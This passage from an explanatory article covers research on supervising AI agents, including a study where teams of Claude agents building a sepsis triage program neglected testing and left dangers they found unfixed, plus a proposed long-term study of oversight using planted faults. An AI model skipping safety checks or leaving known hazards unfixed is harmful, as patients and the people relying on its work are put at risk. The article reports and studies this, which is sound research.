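The scorer checked only that the files existed, not whether they were correct. The study also didn't compare the results with simply telling the model to continue, which might have achieved some of the same gain. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, often tried to save files to a location its sandbox blocked, and needed only to be told that they were missing. Zhao and colleagues say that live steering by people, preferably with many agents, still needs testing.

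### Nobody's job to check the whole

A person directing many agents can't check every connection between them, so it matters whether the agents check these connections themselves. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

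Teams built programs that caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

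Diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, seems to be the main cause of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix a danger they found. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether agents tested the program, discovered the danger and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviour appeared on the news task but explained less of the gap.

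They also tried several ways of reorganising the team. The table shows the average gain on the sepsis task over the ordinary team.

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all agents | 12.5 (could be due to chance) |
| A shared document stating the safety requirements | 15.2 |
| One coder in charge of safety, free to edit any file | 26.4 |
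| The document and the safety lead together | 31.8 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. A reviewer can correctly approve one part and still miss safety problems that arise when the parts run together.

A program that treated everybody would catch every case at an absurd cost, so catching more cases doesn't by itself make a program better. The study used only Claude models, and no person supervised the teams. Still, the teacher could try the approach with little effort by putting one agent in charge of the whole path from cancellation to refund, letting it change any file involved, and giving every agent her five refund rules. The lead agent needs wider access than the others, so she should still keep the live payment key out of its reach.

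### Following the same people for two years

Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first weeks with agents to find out whether people get better or worse at supervising them over time. Comparing newcomers with veterans can't separate the effect of experience from habits that the people who kept using agents already had.

Suppose a study follows 400 developers for two years. Researchers randomly limit half of them to one agent at a time and let the rest run up to eight. Within each half, they randomly assign some people to do one task in ten without AI. Twice a month, the software plants a realistic fault in an agent's work and removes it before anything goes live. The researchers record whether the developer catches the fault and how long that takes. They also count refusals, interruptions and later corrections per 100 actions, so that a switch from one form of control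 to another isn't mistaken for a gain.

Every six months, participants would diagnose faults in unfamiliar code without AI. They would need to use supervised computers, because in an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The tests would stay equally hard, so that a decline in participants' skill would be visible even as models improved.

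With about 100 people on each side of a comparison, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of faults caught from 50% to 40% over the last six months, if each person's results are only weakly related to one another. With 200 on each side, it could lose many participants and still have that chance. It should still test those who leave, since people who give up on supervising may be the most important to include. A smaller group of non-programmers could take part with their own apps and faults that appear in use.

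If people caught a growing share of the planted faults and kept their test scores, the results would support Anthropic's account, even if people approved almost nothing by hand. If they interrupted agents more often but caught fewer faults, the interruption rate would be a misleading measure of control. A decline only among people running eight agents would be a reason to limit the number per person. If regular practice without AI prevented a decline, employers would know how much of the time saved they need to spend on that practice.
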